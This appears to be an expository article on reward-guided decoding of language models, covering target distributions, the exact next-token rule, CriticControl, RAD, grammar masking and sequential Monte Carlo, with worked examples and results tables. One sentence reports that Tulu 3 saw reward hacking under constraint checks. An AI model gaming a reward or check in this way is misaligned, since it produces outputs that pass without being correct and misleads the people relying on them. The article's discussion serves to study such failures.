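# Reward-guided decoding of language models, from toxicity filtering to code and mathematics

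## Steering a language model with a reward

Reward-guided decoding methods control what a language model writes without changing the model. The user supplies a reward, a function that gives each finished output a number, and a sampling procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Early methods mainly targeted tone and content. CriticControl, for example, used a critic, a model that scores unfinished text, to steer generation away from toxic language. Later work applies the same idea to code and mathematics, where a test suite or a proof assistant can supply the reward. The same short piece of probability theory covers all of these cases.

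### Writing token by token

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the network takes in the text so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which yields probabilities that sum to one. The model then produces a token, appends it to its context and repeats the computation, as *Thinking into the Future* (2026) sets out. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes two usual ways to pick the token, which are to draw it at random in proportion to the probabilities or to always take the most probable one (greedy decoding). Reward-guided decoding mostly uses random draws, because a greedy decoder gives only one output per prompt, which leaves no alternatives to reweight.

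The model generates tokens until it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability p(x) of a finished output x is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. We call the unmodified model the base model, and the tokens generated so far a prefix.

This section uses one hypothetical example, a problem whose answer can start with only two tokens, A or B. The base model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. Its answers are correct 10% of the time when they start with A and 60% of the time when they start with B, so its overall pass rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. Always choosing the more probable first token, A, would lower the pass rate to 0.10.

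### What makes a reward verifiable

Some rewards come from a reward model, which developers train on human preferences or labels and use where no program can judge the output, such as when scoring whether a reply is helpful. Others, called verifiable rewards, come from a deterministic program that checks the output. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends verifiable rewards wherever the task allows, on the grounds that they take little compute, return the same score every time and are hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal".

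The term goes back to *Tulu 3* (2024), a project on training open language models, which replaced the learned reward model with a function that returns a fixed value α for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025), every token before the end token gets a reward of 0, and the checker gives a reward of 1 at the end token if the text contains a correct final answer. With this 0-or-1 reward, the expected reward equals the pass rate, which is 0.20 for the base model in the example.

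*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists rewards that come from comparing an output with a known answer, running code against unit tests, and checking constraints such as the format of a reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal proofs checked by the proof assistants Lean and Isabelle, database lookups for factual questions, and wins and losses in games. It also claims that verifiable rewards remove reward model error, so the only remaining failure is a solution that passes the check without being correct, but this is a large exception. Mroueh notes that *Tulu 3* reports reward hacking with constraint checks when training held the model only loosely to its original behaviour.

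Checkers can also reject good outputs. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) wrote a rule-based checker for the second line of a rhyming couplet, which tests metre, rhyme and whether the line ends a sentence. Shakespeare's lines passed it 45% of the time. "Verifiable" therefore describes how the reward is produced, and a builder still has to establish separately whether passing the check means the output is right.

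Many systems use both a learned reward and a checker. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) treats the learned score as a noisy proxy for correctness, which the checker defines by returning 0 or 1. If an output's probability of passing the checker hardly changes with its score, the learned reward offers little guidance.

### Changing the weights or changing the sampling

Training is the better-known way to use a reward. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a procedure in which the model generates several solutions to a question, a checker marks each 1 or 0, and gradient steps adjust the model's weights to make solutions like the successful ones more likely. After many rounds, the developer has a different model, and sampling from it takes no more compute per token than before.

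Decoding methods keep the model's weights fixed and use the reward during generation. The simplest is filtering, which discards an output that fails and draws a new one. In the example, filtering must generate five complete answers on average for each one that passes, and it must do so again for every prompt. However, it works even when only the developer can change the weights. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo for models available only through a commercial interface. This procedure runs several attempts in parallel, weights each by an estimate of how well it will turn out, and copies the promising ones.

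Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that training and decoding are two ways to approximate the same target distribution, which specifies how probable each output should be. Separating the choice of target from the method of sampling from it helps diagnose why a system performs poorly. The target may favor the wrong outputs, or the sampler may not approximate the target well enough, and these problems have different remedies.

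### Two target distributions

Korbak and colleagues show that a model that maximises only expected reward puts all its probability on the best-scoring output, or on the few that tie for best, and loses the fluency and variety of the base model. Both common targets avoid this by reweighting the base model's probabilities.

For a reward r(x) that is either 0 or 1, the natural target is

target(x) = p(x) · r(x) / Z

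where Z is the base model's pass rate. This is the base model conditioned on passing. Failing outputs drop to probability zero, and passing outputs keep their proportions relative to one another. In the example Z is 0.20, so every passing answer becomes five times as probable as before. The target exists only if Z is above zero; a base model that never passes gives the procedure nothing to select.

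The exponential target accepts any numerical reward:

target(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and β is a positive number that the user chooses. With a 0/1 reward, this target multiplies a passing output's base weight by exp(1/β) and leaves a failing output's weight unchanged. More generally, if correct outputs earn δ more than wrong ones, the factor is exp(δ/β), as in a construction in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling the reward α for a correct answer has the same effect as halving β.

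If the base model's pass rate is P, the pass rate under the exponential target is

P · exp(1/β) / (P · exp(1/β) + 1 − P)

For the example with β = 0.5, exp(1/β) is about 7.39, so the pass rate is 1.48 / 2.28, or about 0.65. Even a perfect sampler for this target would return a failing answer about 35% of the time. The following table repeats the calculation for other settings.

| Target | Weight of a pass relative to a fail | Opens with A | Opens with B | Pass rate |
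|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 2.72 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Exponential, β = 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Exponential, β = 0.25 | 54.6 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| 0/1 reward | fails removed | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

β controls how far the reward can shift the output from the base model's. A large β changes the base model's output very little. As β shrinks, the exponential target approaches the 0/1 target. The exponential form suits graded rewards. It also works better than the 0/1 form when the checker wrongly rejects good answers, because those answers keep some probability.

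The same β appears in training. A standard training objective for a model with output distribution π is the expected reward minus β · KL(π‖p). The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖p) is the average of log(π(x)/p(x)) over outputs drawn from π, and it measures how far π has moved from the base model. Substituting the definition of the exponential target gives

expected reward − β · KL(π‖p) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖target)

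The term β · log Z does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest exactly when π equals the exponential target. Korbak and colleagues base their argument on this equivalence.

Values of β do not carry over from every training paper, however. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Mroueh derives the resulting pass rate, ignoring clipping and imperfect optimisation. At a base pass rate of 0.20 the standard deviation is 0.4, so a nominal β of 0.5 is equivalent to 0.2 in the plain formula. The target pass rate for the first round is then about 0.97, rather than the 0.65 that the plain formula gives for a β of 0.5.

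### The value of a prefix and the exact next-token rule

Both targets assign weights to finished outputs, but the model chooses one token at a time. The value of a prefix extends these weights to partial outputs. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) defines this value, V(prefix), as the expected weight of the finished output if the base model completes the prefix. For the 0/1 target, the weight is the reward itself, so V(prefix) is the probability that the finished output passes. For the exponential target, V(prefix) is the expectation of exp(r(x)/β).

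The exponential target requires exponentiating each reward before averaging. After A, at β = 0.5, this gives a value of 0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.64, whereas exponentiating the average reward would give exp(0.1/0.5) = 1.22. Hwang and colleagues nevertheless train their estimator on the plain average reward, accept the resulting bias, and report that it performs well against the more demanding exact form. In the example, this shortcut would have a small effect, with 60% of answers starting with A instead of 58%.

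The rule for choosing tokens follows in two steps. To find how probable a prefix is under the target, add up the target probabilities of all its completions. Every completion shares the factor p(prefix), and what remains of the sum is the prefix's value, so the total is

target(prefix) = p(prefix) · V(prefix) / Z

Now write this equation for the prefix with one more token and divide it by the equation for the prefix alone. Z cancels, and the result is

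guided(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix) · V(prefix + token) / V(prefix)

The new probability of each next token is the base model's probability multiplied by the value after the token and divided by the value before it. The new probabilities sum to one without further adjustment, because the value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) prove this recursion in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, where they call the values optimal twist functions.

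For the 0/1 target in the example, the value is 0.20 before the first token, 0.1 after A and 0.6 after B. The guided probability of A is 0.8 × 0.1/0.20 = 0.4, and that of B is 0.2 × 0.6/0.20 = 0.6. A correct answer is six times less likely after A than after B, but A remains a common opening because the base model uses it so often that it contributes 0.08 of the 0.20 total probability of a correct answer. Always opening with B would discard the correct answers that begin with A. With the exponential target at β = 0.5, the corresponding values are 2.28, 1.64 and 4.83, and the guided probabilities are 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B.

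The sampler has to apply the rule at every token. If it guided only the first token and left the rest to the base model, the pass rate would be 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40. When it guides every token, the value ratios multiply together, and each denominator cancels the numerator before it. The product is the weight of the finished output divided by Z, so the sampler draws exactly from the target distribution.

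Yang and Klein derive the case where the reward is 0 or 1 from Bayes' rule. The probability of a token, given that the finished text will have some attribute, is proportional to its base probability times the probability of the attribute once the token is added. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) extends the rule to targets that also raise the base model's probabilities to a power. In Yang and Klein's couplet test on 154 opening lines, unguided GPT2-Medium succeeded 0% of the time, a fine-tuned version 21%, and the guided model 44%, though guidance made the text somewhat less grammatical. They attribute the lack of a guarantee to two approximations, considering only the 200 most probable tokens at each step and using a trained classifier in place of the true value.

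### Why the value has to be estimated

Almost nobody who builds such a system knows the true value, because it is an average over every possible completion. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to write, there are about 10^470 completions. The value can be calculated exactly in some toy problems. For example, Rohatgi and colleagues consider a base model that picks the letters a, b and c with equal probability, where an output passes if it contains no c. A prefix with no c and k letters still to write then has a value of (2/3)^k. There is no such formula for real language models, and Rohatgi and colleagues note that computing the value is typically intractable.

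One can approximate the value of a prefix by letting the base model finish it many times and averaging the rewards, but Hwang and colleagues judge that doing this during generation quickly takes too much computation. They instead fit a model to attempts recorded beforehand, and Yang and Klein similarly train their classifier on prefixes labelled with the eventual outcome. In both cases the sampler uses a critic's estimate, so errors in the estimate distort the token probabilities. If a critic in the example estimated the value after B as 0.3 instead of 0.6, the sampler would start with A 57% of the time instead of 40%, after renormalisation.

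## From toxicity filtering to other goals

The early work on tone and content mostly used GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers used a classifier to provide the reward for avoiding abuse, keeping to a subject or producing favourable film reviews. Later groups applied the same general procedure to filling gaps in a text, to grammars and to code.

### Steering a frozen model before CriticControl

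PPLM (plug-and-play language models), introduced in 2019, places a small attribute classifier on top of the base model. At each token, it computes how the model's internal activations would have to change to raise the classifier's score, shifts them in that direction and recomputes the next-token probabilities. Deng and Raffel (2023) estimate in *Reward-Augmented Decoding* that this takes about four times as much computation as plain sampling, because every token requires two forward passes and one backward pass through the base model.

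Yang and Klein's FUDGE dropped the gradients and reweighted candidate tokens with a classifier. GeDi (2020) and DExperts (2021) use two additional language models for opposite kinds of text, such as toxic and harmless. They lower the probability of tokens that are much more probable under the toxic model than under the harmless one. One pass through each additional model covers the whole vocabulary. Deng and Raffel estimate that, on GPT-2 Large, GeDi takes 1.9 times as much compute as plain sampling and DExperts takes 3.0 times as much.

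All four methods leave the base model's weights unchanged, but the text they produced was often less fluent. *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the external classifiers, which are trained separately from the model they steer. The paper's method, CriticControl, uses a critic that learns from the base model's output.

### CriticControl step by step

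GPT-2 completes a prompt without any steering, and a reward model then scores the finished text. For topic control, the reward model is BART-Large-MNLI, a general-purpose model that can rate how relevant a text is to any named topic. The critic, a small network attached to the frozen GPT-2, trains on many of these scored completions and learns to predict the final score from a prefix.

During generation, CriticControl takes the ten most probable next tokens and multiplies the probability of each by the ratio of values from the exact next-token rule, with the critic's estimates as the values. The denominator keeps the ten adjusted probabilities on the same scale as the thousands that CriticControl leaves unchanged. If the method adjusted the whole vocabulary, the denominator would cancel, since it is the same for every token.

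Kim and colleagues trained the critic on seven topics, including computers, religion and the military, and gave GPT-2 prompts unrelated to the topic. CriticControl's texts were on topic 89% of the time, compared with 78% for FUDGE, 45% for PPLM and 16% for unguided GPT-2. For topics absent from the critic's training, such as food and games, CriticControl's success rate was 73%. The paper also reports perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under another language model, in this case GPT2-XL. Lower values usually go with more fluent text. CriticControl's perplexity was 17.19, compared with 69.08 for FUDGE and 14.06 for GPT-2.

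CriticControl's lead over FUDGE is probably smaller than the difference between these figures. Human raters judged CriticControl's success, whereas the FUDGE and PPLM figures come from the FUDGE paper, which counted topic words. When annotators compared the two methods' texts directly, they found CriticControl's more relevant in 53% of cases and FUDGE's in 32%, with the rest tied. They found CriticControl's more fluent in 46% of cases and FUDGE's in 34%.

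The topic experiment also used greedy decoding instead of sampling from the target distribution. At each step, CriticControl chose the token with the highest guided probability, subject to a penalty on repetition. Greedy decoding favours predictable words, which may account for part of the low perplexity. It also loses the variety of the target distribution, as always opening with B did in the earlier example, but this hardly matters for topic control, where one relevant paragraph is enough.

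In the sentiment experiment, Kim and colleagues sampled from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. A classifier labelled 90% of CriticControl's film reviews positive, compared with 84% of GeDi's. But when human annotators compared pairs of texts for positivity, they preferred each method's text in 35% of pairs and rated the remaining 30% equal. The reward classifier and the evaluation classifier were both DistilBERT models tuned on the same collection of film reviews, so the automatic score may overstate CriticControl's success.

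The detoxification experiment used GPT-2 Large as the base model and prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection designed to elicit toxic text. CriticControl was trained on 90,000 of these prompts, and the test used 10,000 harmless-looking ones. Google's Perspective service scored the output. The toxic rate was 0.081 for CriticControl, 0.128 for DExperts and 0.520 for plain GPT-2. Annotators comparing test samples also rated CriticControl's texts less toxic than those from DExperts or plain GPT-2.

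These rates may not be directly comparable. Kim and colleagues copied the figures for the other methods from earlier work, which counts a prompt as toxic if at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. For their own method, they describe scoring 10,000 generated sentences, so it is unclear whether 0.081 measures the same thing. Perspective also changes over time, so scores from different years are not comparable.

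### Reward-Augmented Decoding

Deng and Raffel ran into the second problem and rescored most of the older methods' texts in mid-2023. The measured toxicity of plain GPT-2 Large fell from 0.520 to 0.257, although its output was unchanged. They designed their method, Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD), mainly to reduce the computation guidance requires.

A critic that scores 20 candidate tokens at every step can easily require more computation than the base model. In many classifiers, each token's representation depends on the tokens on both sides of it, so adding a token means processing the whole text again. RAD uses a unidirectional reward model, a version of GPT-2 Small in which a token's representation depends only on the tokens before it. Adding a token leaves earlier representations unchanged, so the system can store and reuse them. For 20 candidates over 20 steps, ignoring the prompt,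 the reward model processes 400 tokens instead of 4,200. In general, the number of tokens it processes grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than the square of the length.

Deng and Raffel estimate that RAD still takes 3.4 times as much computation as plain sampling on GPT-2 Large. On the much larger LLaMA 65B, the same small reward model adds only 3%. RAD also needs additional memory, which grows with the number of candidates and reduces throughput.

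For each of the k most probable tokens, RAD predicts a reward ρ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the token's probability by exp(βρ). Here β multiplies the reward instead of dividing it as in the exponential target above, so a larger β means stronger steering. At β = 100, a difference of 0.05 in predicted reward changes the relative probability of two tokens by a factor of about 148.

Such strong settings magnify the error from exponentiating a predicted average reward, a shortcut that Hwang and colleagues also take. In the A/B example, outputs would still begin with A 40% of the time under the exact rule at this strength. Exponentiating the average rewards of 0.1 and 0.6 favours B by a further factor of exp(50), so A would almost never be chosen. This is acceptable for a toxicity filter, which needs only some harmless continuation, but a system that searches for rare correct programs could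 lose most of its routes to a solution.

The following table sets the two rounds of toxicity scoring side by side. The RAD rows use 20 candidate tokens.

| Method on GPT-2 Large | Toxic rate reported by Kim and colleagues | Toxic rate in Deng and Raffel's 2023 scoring | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.520 | 0.257 | 11.31 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.240 | 32.58 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.055 | 60.03 |
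| DExperts | 0.128 | 0.021 | 32.41 |
| CriticControl | 0.081 | – | 17.02 |
| RAD, β = 50 | – | 0.014 | 13.06 |
| RAD, β = 100 | – | 0.005 | 13.70 |
| RAD, β = 300 | – | 0.001 | 19.97 |

RAD removes nearly all the toxicity that Perspective detects, with a small loss of fluency, although at β = 300 the text also becomes less varied. Quark, which trains the base model, had a toxic rate of 0.035 at a perplexity of 12.47, but that rate was measured with an older version of Perspective.

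Changing the sentiment of a text proved harder. Given prompts with a negative tone, GPT-2 Large produced positive continuations 0% of the time and DExperts 36%. With 50 candidates, RAD reached 52% at about the same perplexity as DExperts, and 64% at its strongest setting, where perplexity rose to 39. But at a perplexity of about 14.5, Quark reached 47% and RAD 35%. Deng and Raffel point out that Quark had an advantage because it was trained with the same classifier used to measure success.

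On LLaMA 65B, RAD at β = 100 lowered the toxic rate from 0.215 to 0.081, a much weaker effect than on GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel suspect this is because LLaMA and GPT-2 split text into tokens differently, so the reward model receives token sequences unlike those in its training data. They recommend using a reward model from the same family as the base model.

### Why toxicity is an easy case

Most of what a language model produces is already harmless. In the 2023 scoring, GPT-2 Large produced no toxic continuations in 25 samples for 74% of the prompts. At least 74% of its individual continuations therefore pass, so the 0/1 target makes a passing output at most 1.35 times as probable as before. Correct programs can be much rarer. If a program has thirty lines and each line is independently right with probability 0.95, the whole program is right only 21% of the time, and the target has to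 raise the probability of correct programs by a factor of 4.7. This factor rises quickly with a longer program or a weaker model.

Offensive content also tends to be concentrated in a few words. Kim and colleagues describe the Perspective evaluation as based on the most toxic token of a sentence. When a candidate token is an insult, the critic can detect it immediately, with little need to predict the rest of the text, and a different word usually fixes the problem. In a program, by contrast, a wrong comparison operator is an ordinary token. Whether it is wrong may depend on lines not yet generated, and if it is, the program will not pass even if all the later lines are correct.

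A toxicity classifier also returns a graded score for any text, finished or not, so a change from 0.3 to 0.2 helps show which way to steer. A test suite that requires every test to pass gives a program with one wrong line the same 0 as complete nonsense, and it usually cannot run on an unfinished program. The critic then has to learn graded scores from rewards that are mostly zeros, with a few ones.

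How often the base model produces acceptable outputs matters at least as much as the subject. Zhao and colleagues reversed the toxicity task by trying to generate toxic stories with a small model trained on children's tales. The target distribution contained only stories to which a classifier assigned a toxicity probability above 99%. Finding one by sampling from the base model could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Weighting complete samples generally failed because none met the threshold. Sampling with a learned critic came close to the target distribution, and needed far fewer samples when the critic adjusted the next-token probabilities directly than when it only selected among drafts from the base model.

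### Filling gaps in a text

In infilling, the model writes a passage that leads naturally into a given ending. Zhao and colleagues had the model write 15 tokens to precede a fixed ten-token continuation. The reward is the probability that the base model assigns to this continuation given the new passage. Very few passages make ten particular tokens likely, and the reward can be computed only once the passage is complete.

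Zhao and colleagues measured how well each method samples by estimating the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the sampler's distribution and the target. They compared four methods that train a critic with two that train the sampler itself. The lowest divergence was 0.98 for toxic stories, with a smoother version of the target, 0.55 for one-star product reviews, and 13.27 for infilling. On average (geometric mean), an output of the review sampler is about 1.7 times as probable under the sampler as under the target, while for infilling the factor is about 580,000.

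The best infilling result came from a method that trains the sampler on exact examples of the target, which are easy to obtain in this task by letting the base model write 25 tokens and treating the last ten as the given ending. The best critic-based sampler had a divergence of 20.34, compared with 60.93 for the one whose critic was trained with FUDGE's method. The task was difficult partly because one network had to handle 2,000 different endings. Even so, a critic that works well for sentiment may be of little use when the reward depends on the exact form of the text that follows.

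### Constraints and grammars

For some goals, a program can check whether a prefix breaks a rule. The usual technique is masking, which sets to zero the probability of every token that would break the rule and rescales the others. Masking requires no critic, and the output never contains a forbidden token.

Masking can still lead to dead ends. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, asked for a continuation of "The Fed says" using only words of five letters or fewer. Masking produced "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The mask allowed "mortg" because it has five letters, but completing it as "mortgage" would break the limit. Beam search, which looks for the most probable complete text, can instead favor very short answers. With a wide search it returned the single word "no". The probability of that answer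 is only about eight in a million, but any individual longer sentence is even less probable.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a small example in which one can calculate the distortion exactly. The grammar permits the string 00000 and all 16 five-digit strings of zeros and ones that start with 1. The base model assigns all strings equal probability, so each of the 17 permitted strings should have probability 1/17. With masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 appears with probability 1/2.

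The error comes from using the wrong values for prefixes. After a 1, every completion is valid, so the value is 1. After a 0, only one completion in 16 is valid, so the value is 1/16. The value of the empty prefix is their average, 17/32. The exact rule therefore gives the digit 0 a probability of 1/2 × (1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17. Masking treats both values as 1 because neither digit breaks the grammar yet.

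In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed a correction called grammar-aligned decoding. As *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains, they define the expected future grammaticality of a prefix as the probability that the base model's continuation will be valid. This is the value of the prefix when the reward is 1 for grammatical output and 0 otherwise. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts with estimates that are too high and subtracts the probability of each invalid prefix it finds while sampling. In the example, the invalid prefixes after a first 0 are 01, 001, 0001 and 00001. Together they account for 15/16 of the probability, and once ASAp removes them, its estimate is exact.

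Output can violate a real grammar in far more ways. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp must encounter each error before accounting for it, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the output. When that happens, ASAp becomes about as slow as discarding invalid samples and drawing again. It suits tasks in which a few common errors make up most of the probability of invalid output.

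Lew and colleagues correct the same distortion by weighting the drafts. Whenever the mask removes tokens, their method multiplies the draft's weight by the total probability the base model gave to the permitted tokens. In the digit example, a draft of 00000 loses half its weight at each of four steps and ends with 1/16, while drafts that start with 1 keep a weight of 1. Masking produces both kinds equally often, so after weighting, 00000 has the correct share of (1/16) / (1/16 + 1) = 1/17. The method is a form of sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), which uses such weights to choose which drafts to copy. For the five-letter rule, it produced a continuation that opens with "it will buy $100B in debt per month".

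Lew and colleagues use the same framework to fill the blanks in a sentence template and to find text that is probable after several different prompts at once. In the second task, choosing tokens based on all the prompts approximated the target distribution more closely than following one prompt and using the others only for weighting. Their workshop paper gives preliminary demonstrations but no benchmark scores.

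The best correction depends on the available hardware and time. *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) compares ASAp and SMC with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly revises a complete output. All three converge to the correct distribution. SMC uses graphics processors efficiently but needs more memory, while the other two can stop whenever time runs out.

### Adding checks on meaning

A grammar ensures that a database query is well formed, but not that it makes sense. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) added checks on whether the output makes sense and tested them on four tasks.

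The system treats fast and slow checks differently. A grammar parser can test all possible next tokens quickly, so the system uses it to mask out invalid ones. Running code or simulating a plan for every token in the vocabulary would take far too long, so the system runs these checks only on the token or line the model has just written and uses the result to adjust the draft's weight. The weights also correct for the masking. When they become too uneven, the system resamples the drafts. The main experiments use ten drafts.

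The four tasks give an idea of what a partial check can look like:

- In goal inference, the model translates a description of a block-stacking problem into a formal goal. The check simulates a given plan and compares the resulting state with the part of the goal written so far.
- In molecular synthesis, the model writes new molecules in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. A validator tests each unfinished string. The final score measures drug-likeness, which the validator does not test.
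- In the data-science task, taken from the DS-1000 benchmark, the model writes Python code. The system runs all complete statements on a test case and looks for runtime errors. It advances one line at a time, since half a statement cannot run.
- In the text-to-SQL task, from the Spider benchmark, the model turns questions into database queries. The check establishes whether each column belongs to one of the tables in the query.

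The base models are versions of Llama 3 and 3.1, with 70 billion parameters for data science and 8 billion for the other tasks. The scores below are averages over the drafts, using their final weights, not the success rate of a single chosen answer.

| Task | Base model | Grammar mask only | All checks, no resampling | All checks with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.257 | 0.419 |
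| Molecular synthesis | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.404 | 0.577 |
| Data science | 0.213 | – | 0.346 | 0.407 |
| Text-to-SQL | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.618 | 0.620 |

Data science has no entry for the grammar mask because the base model already reliably wrote valid Python. In the other tasks, the mask alone helped little, and most of the improvement came from the checks on meaning and from resampling. Correcting the distortion that masking causes had a modest effect. Loula and colleagues conclude that this distortion may be less severe in code-like tasks than in ordinary prose, so a builder with limited time should probably start with better checks.

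Resampling helped in every task except text-to-SQL. In goal inference, ten drafts with resampling beat 50 without it. In the other three tasks, the full method used a tenth as many drafts as the version without resampling and did at least as well. The checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token, and many ran on CPUs while the GPU ran the model.

Unlike CriticControl and RAD, this system has no learned critic. It applies the checks directly to the prefix, which avoids training but limits the information in the weights. A pass-or-fail check on an unfinished program returns 1 until something fails and 0 from then on. It can eliminate a draft that has already crashed, but it cannot show which of two drafts that still run is more likely to end in a correct program.

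Loula and colleagues grouped equivalent outputs, added up their weights and measured how well the totals correlated with the actual scores. The correlation was about 0.8 in three of the four tasks, but only 0.37 in data science, where code can run without errors and still compute the wrong answer.

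## Checking whether a reward can guide generation

Before writing a sampler, a builder can test the reward on a few hundred outputs from the base model. This can reveal several problems, including a check that is only weakly related to correctness, as in the data-science task.

The reward does not have to be differentiable. PPLM needs gradients to shift the model's internal activations, but the exact next-token rule and the weights in sequential Monte Carlo only multiply numbers, so a compiler or a proof assistant can supply the reward just as a neural network can, if it meets the requirements in the following table.

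| Requirement | Test to run first | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The system can call the reward at decoding time | Score outputs for real prompts, using only information a user would supply | The checker needs an answer key or hidden tests |
| The weights are finite and non-negative | Score empty, truncated and malformed outputs along with normal ones | Missing values, negative weights, numerical overflow |
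| The reward is cheap and repeatable | Time 100 calls, then score the same 100 outputs five times | Scoring takes longer than generating, or the scores differ between runs |
| The reward extends to prefixes | Cut outputs at several points, let the base model finish each prefix many times, and compare the average reward with the critic's score | The critic's scores do not follow the averages, or stay flat until the last token |
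| The base model sometimes succeeds | Draw 300 outputs for each of several prompts | No output passes |
| The reward tracks the real goal | Have someone who knows the task judge outputs that passed and outputs that failed | Many passing outputs are wrong, or many failing ones are right |

Filtering and best-of-N score only finished outputs, so they do not need the reward to be extended to prefixes. Best-of-N can also use negative rewards, because it only compares rewards and keeps the output with the highest one. The remaining requirements apply to both methods.

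### Calling the reward during generation

Some checkers work during training but not when someone uses the system. A program that compares answers with an answer key can grade solved problems, but a new problem comes without a key. A proof assistant can check a proof of any statement written in its formal language, including a new one. Tests for code may be only partly available, since a user may supply a few, but the tests that determine a benchmark score are hidden.

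If the checker is available only during training, developers can fit a critic to its past results and guide generation with the critic alone, as CriticControl did with its topic scores. This limits the system's accuracy. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a backtracking sampler, which sometimes deletes tokens it has already written. If the sampler can also apply the exact reward to finished outputs, its output distribution converges to the target even when the critic's errors on prefixes stay the same size. Without the exact reward, convergence is impossible because the sampler has no way to separate good finished outputs from those the critic scores too highly.

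The weights must be finite and non-negative because the sampler treats them as proportions. A reward that can be negative needs the exponential target, which makes every weight positive. But in 32-bit arithmetic, exp(r/β) overflows once r/β passes about 88, as it does with a reward of 1 and β = 0.01. The usual remedy is to store the logarithms of the weights and subtract the largest one before exponentiating. This multiplies all the weights by the same constant, so their proportions do not change. A builder also has to decide how to score a timeout or a crashed checker, and what the sampler does when every draft has weight zero.

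Scoring time depends mainly on how often the sampler calls the reward. Suppose a test suite takes two seconds and a program has 500 tokens. Running the suite once on each of 32 finished drafts takes 64 seconds on one processor. Running it on 20 candidate tokens at every step would take 10,000 runs, or more than five hours, and most of those runs would fail only because the code was unfinished.

As with RAD, the extra computation from calling a learned reward at every token depends on the reward model's size relative to the base model. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, score ten candidate tokens per step with DeBERTa-v3-large, a medium-sized text classifier. They estimate that this adds 4.3 times the base model's own computation for GPT-2 Large, but only 0.47 times for Llama 2 7B. Drawing ten complete outputs instead of one adds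 nine times the base model's computation in both cases.

Even if a reward is only occasionally inconsistent, most of the accepted outputs can be wrong. Suppose 1% of the base model's programs are correct and always pass the tests, while each wrong program has a 2% chance of passing because one test depends on timing. Of 10,000 programs, 100 correct ones and about 198 wrong ones will pass, so about two thirds of the accepted programs are wrong. If the results of each run are independent, rerunning the tests on the accepted programs and keeping those that pass again leaves only about four wrong ones.

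Even a perfectly repeatable reward may measure the wrong thing, so the last test in the table requires human judgement. The sample should include plenty of outputs that passed, because guidance makes these more common, including any false positives. Outputs that failed show whether the checker is too strict, as the couplet checker was with Shakespeare.

### Scoring unfinished text

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of complete replies in which a person has marked one as better. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss,

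loss = −log σ(r(better reply) − r(worse reply))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts the difference in scores into a probability that the first reply wins. ARGS, a decoding method published in 2024, takes a reward model trained this way and applies it to every prefix during generation.

Rashid and colleagues prove that the scores of these prefixes can be arbitrary. The training loss depends only on the scores of complete replies, so a prefix could have any score without changing the loss. For example, a reward model could score every unfinished text 0 and every complete reply correctly. This model would be perfect by the training objective, but a system guided by it would follow the base model until the last token.

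This result describes what the loss permits, and a real network may do better. The network applies the same computation to finished and unfinished text, so what it learns about one can carry over to the other. In a test on summarising Reddit posts with GPT-2 Large, ARGS raised the average reward from −0.11 without guidance to 1.57, which would be impossible if its prefix scores were meaningless.

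Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model on prefixes as well. They assume that if one reply is better than another, each of its prefixes is better than the other reply's prefix of the same length. With this training, the average reward on the summaries rose from 1.57 to 2.06 with greedy decoding, which ARGS also uses, and to 2.36 with sampling. Each average covers 100 summaries and has a standard error of about 0.2. If the samples are independent, the gain with greedy decoding is only about 1.7 standard errors of the difference, so the evidence that prefix training itself caused the improvement is moderate.

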